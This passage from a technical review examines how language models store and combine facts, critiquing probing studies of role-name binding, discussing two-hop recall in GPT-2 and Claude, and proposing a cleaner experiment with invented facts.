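The amount of practice also differs. Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained on 300,000 questions, six for each of 50,000 people. Ma and colleagues' extra training used about 470 sentences. Their results are good evidence that ten paraphrases and a little fine-tuning are not enough to make these facts usable, but weaker evidence about what the models could learn from more training.

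Ma and colleagues also looked for the roles in the hidden states. They joined the state for a role, such as "director", to the state for a name, such as "Paxton", and trained a linear probe to decide whether the two matched. The probe's score for role *e* and name *a* has the form

$$S(e, a) = u \cdot h_e + v \cdot h_a + b$$

This probe could not have worked properly even if the model had represented every role perfectly. In any sentence with two roles and two names,

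$$S(\text{director}, \text{Paxton}) + S(\text{producer}, \text{Helen}) = S(\text{director}, \text{Helen}) + S(\text{producer}, \text{Paxton})$$

because each side adds up the same four terms. A correct probe would need positive scores on the left and negative scores on the right, which is impossible. It can learn which roles and names tend to appear in matching pairs, but it can't compare a role with a name.

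The researchers also tried probes with a hidden layer, which can make such comparisons, but these also did poorly. The scores are hard to interpret, though. A probe that labeled every pair a match would have a precision of about 0.47, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.64, while the trained probes all scored below 0.5. Some scores for the largest models were near zero, so the probes may have learned to label almost every pair a mismatch.

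Another of the study's probes multiplies the two states together, as an attention head does, so it can compare them directly. On average, it scored roles paired with their correct names higher than roles paired with unrelated words, but some of that difference could come from the probe distinguishing names from other words. The study's evidence about the models' outputs is therefore stronger than its evidence about what their hidden states contain.

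### Combining two stored facts

To answer "What did Tom Cruise's mother do for a living?", a model must recall that his mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer and then recall her occupation. The process Geva and colleagues describe suggests why this might be difficult. Early feed-forward blocks add facts about a subject, and attention in the upper layers supplies the answer. In the 48-layer GPT-2, most of the heads whose weights link subjects to answers are in layers 24 to 45. By the time the mother's identity reaches the last position, the early layers that would add facts about her have already run there.

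The model could still answer if its upper layers also stored facts about her. Otherwise, writing her name first would help, because the early layers could then process it like any other subject. This is an inference from sentences that need only one fact, so it suggests a possible obstacle but doesn't show how often the model would fail.

Some models can answer a question by internally combining two facts. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, its answer about how many legs a web-spinning animal has changed from eight to six. If the model had only memorized that web-spinning animals have eight legs, its answer should not have changed this way, so it must have used the animal as an intermediate step. But facts about spiders are common in training data, so the result may not extend to facts about people whom few texts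 mention.

Recall and reasoning may also depend on different parts of a model. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri et al., 2025) reports that disabling components associated with recall lowered accuracy by 15% on recall questions but only about 2% on reasoning questions. Disabling components associated with reasoning lowered accuracy by 3% on recall questions and 14% on reasoning questions. The study had only 30 questions of each type, so a drop of 15 percentage points would mean four or five extra mistakes.

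Its reasoning questions also don't test whether a model can combine stored facts. In one example, the model must name the continent Paris is in, but the question includes both facts it needs: Paris is the French capital, and France is in Europe. In others, the model must work out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from sentences in the prompt. A model could do well on all of these and still be unable to retrieve the second of two facts from its weights.

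A better test would train the model on invented facts in separate documents, for example that Anya Forger's mentor is Daniel Reeve and that Daniel Reeve lives in Oslo. The training text would need to word each fact in varied ways, and the researcher would first check that the model can answer questions about each fact alone. The model would then have to say where Anya's mentor lives, writing only the answer. If it succeeded, the researcher could replace its internal representation of Daniel with that of someone who lives in Lima. If the answer then changed to "Lima", that would be good evidence that the model was using one stored fact to find another.

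Requiring an immediate answer also matters for reversed questions. A model that can write at length before answering might find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother until it reached Tom Cruise. It would get the right answer using only the direction it had learned, from son to mother.
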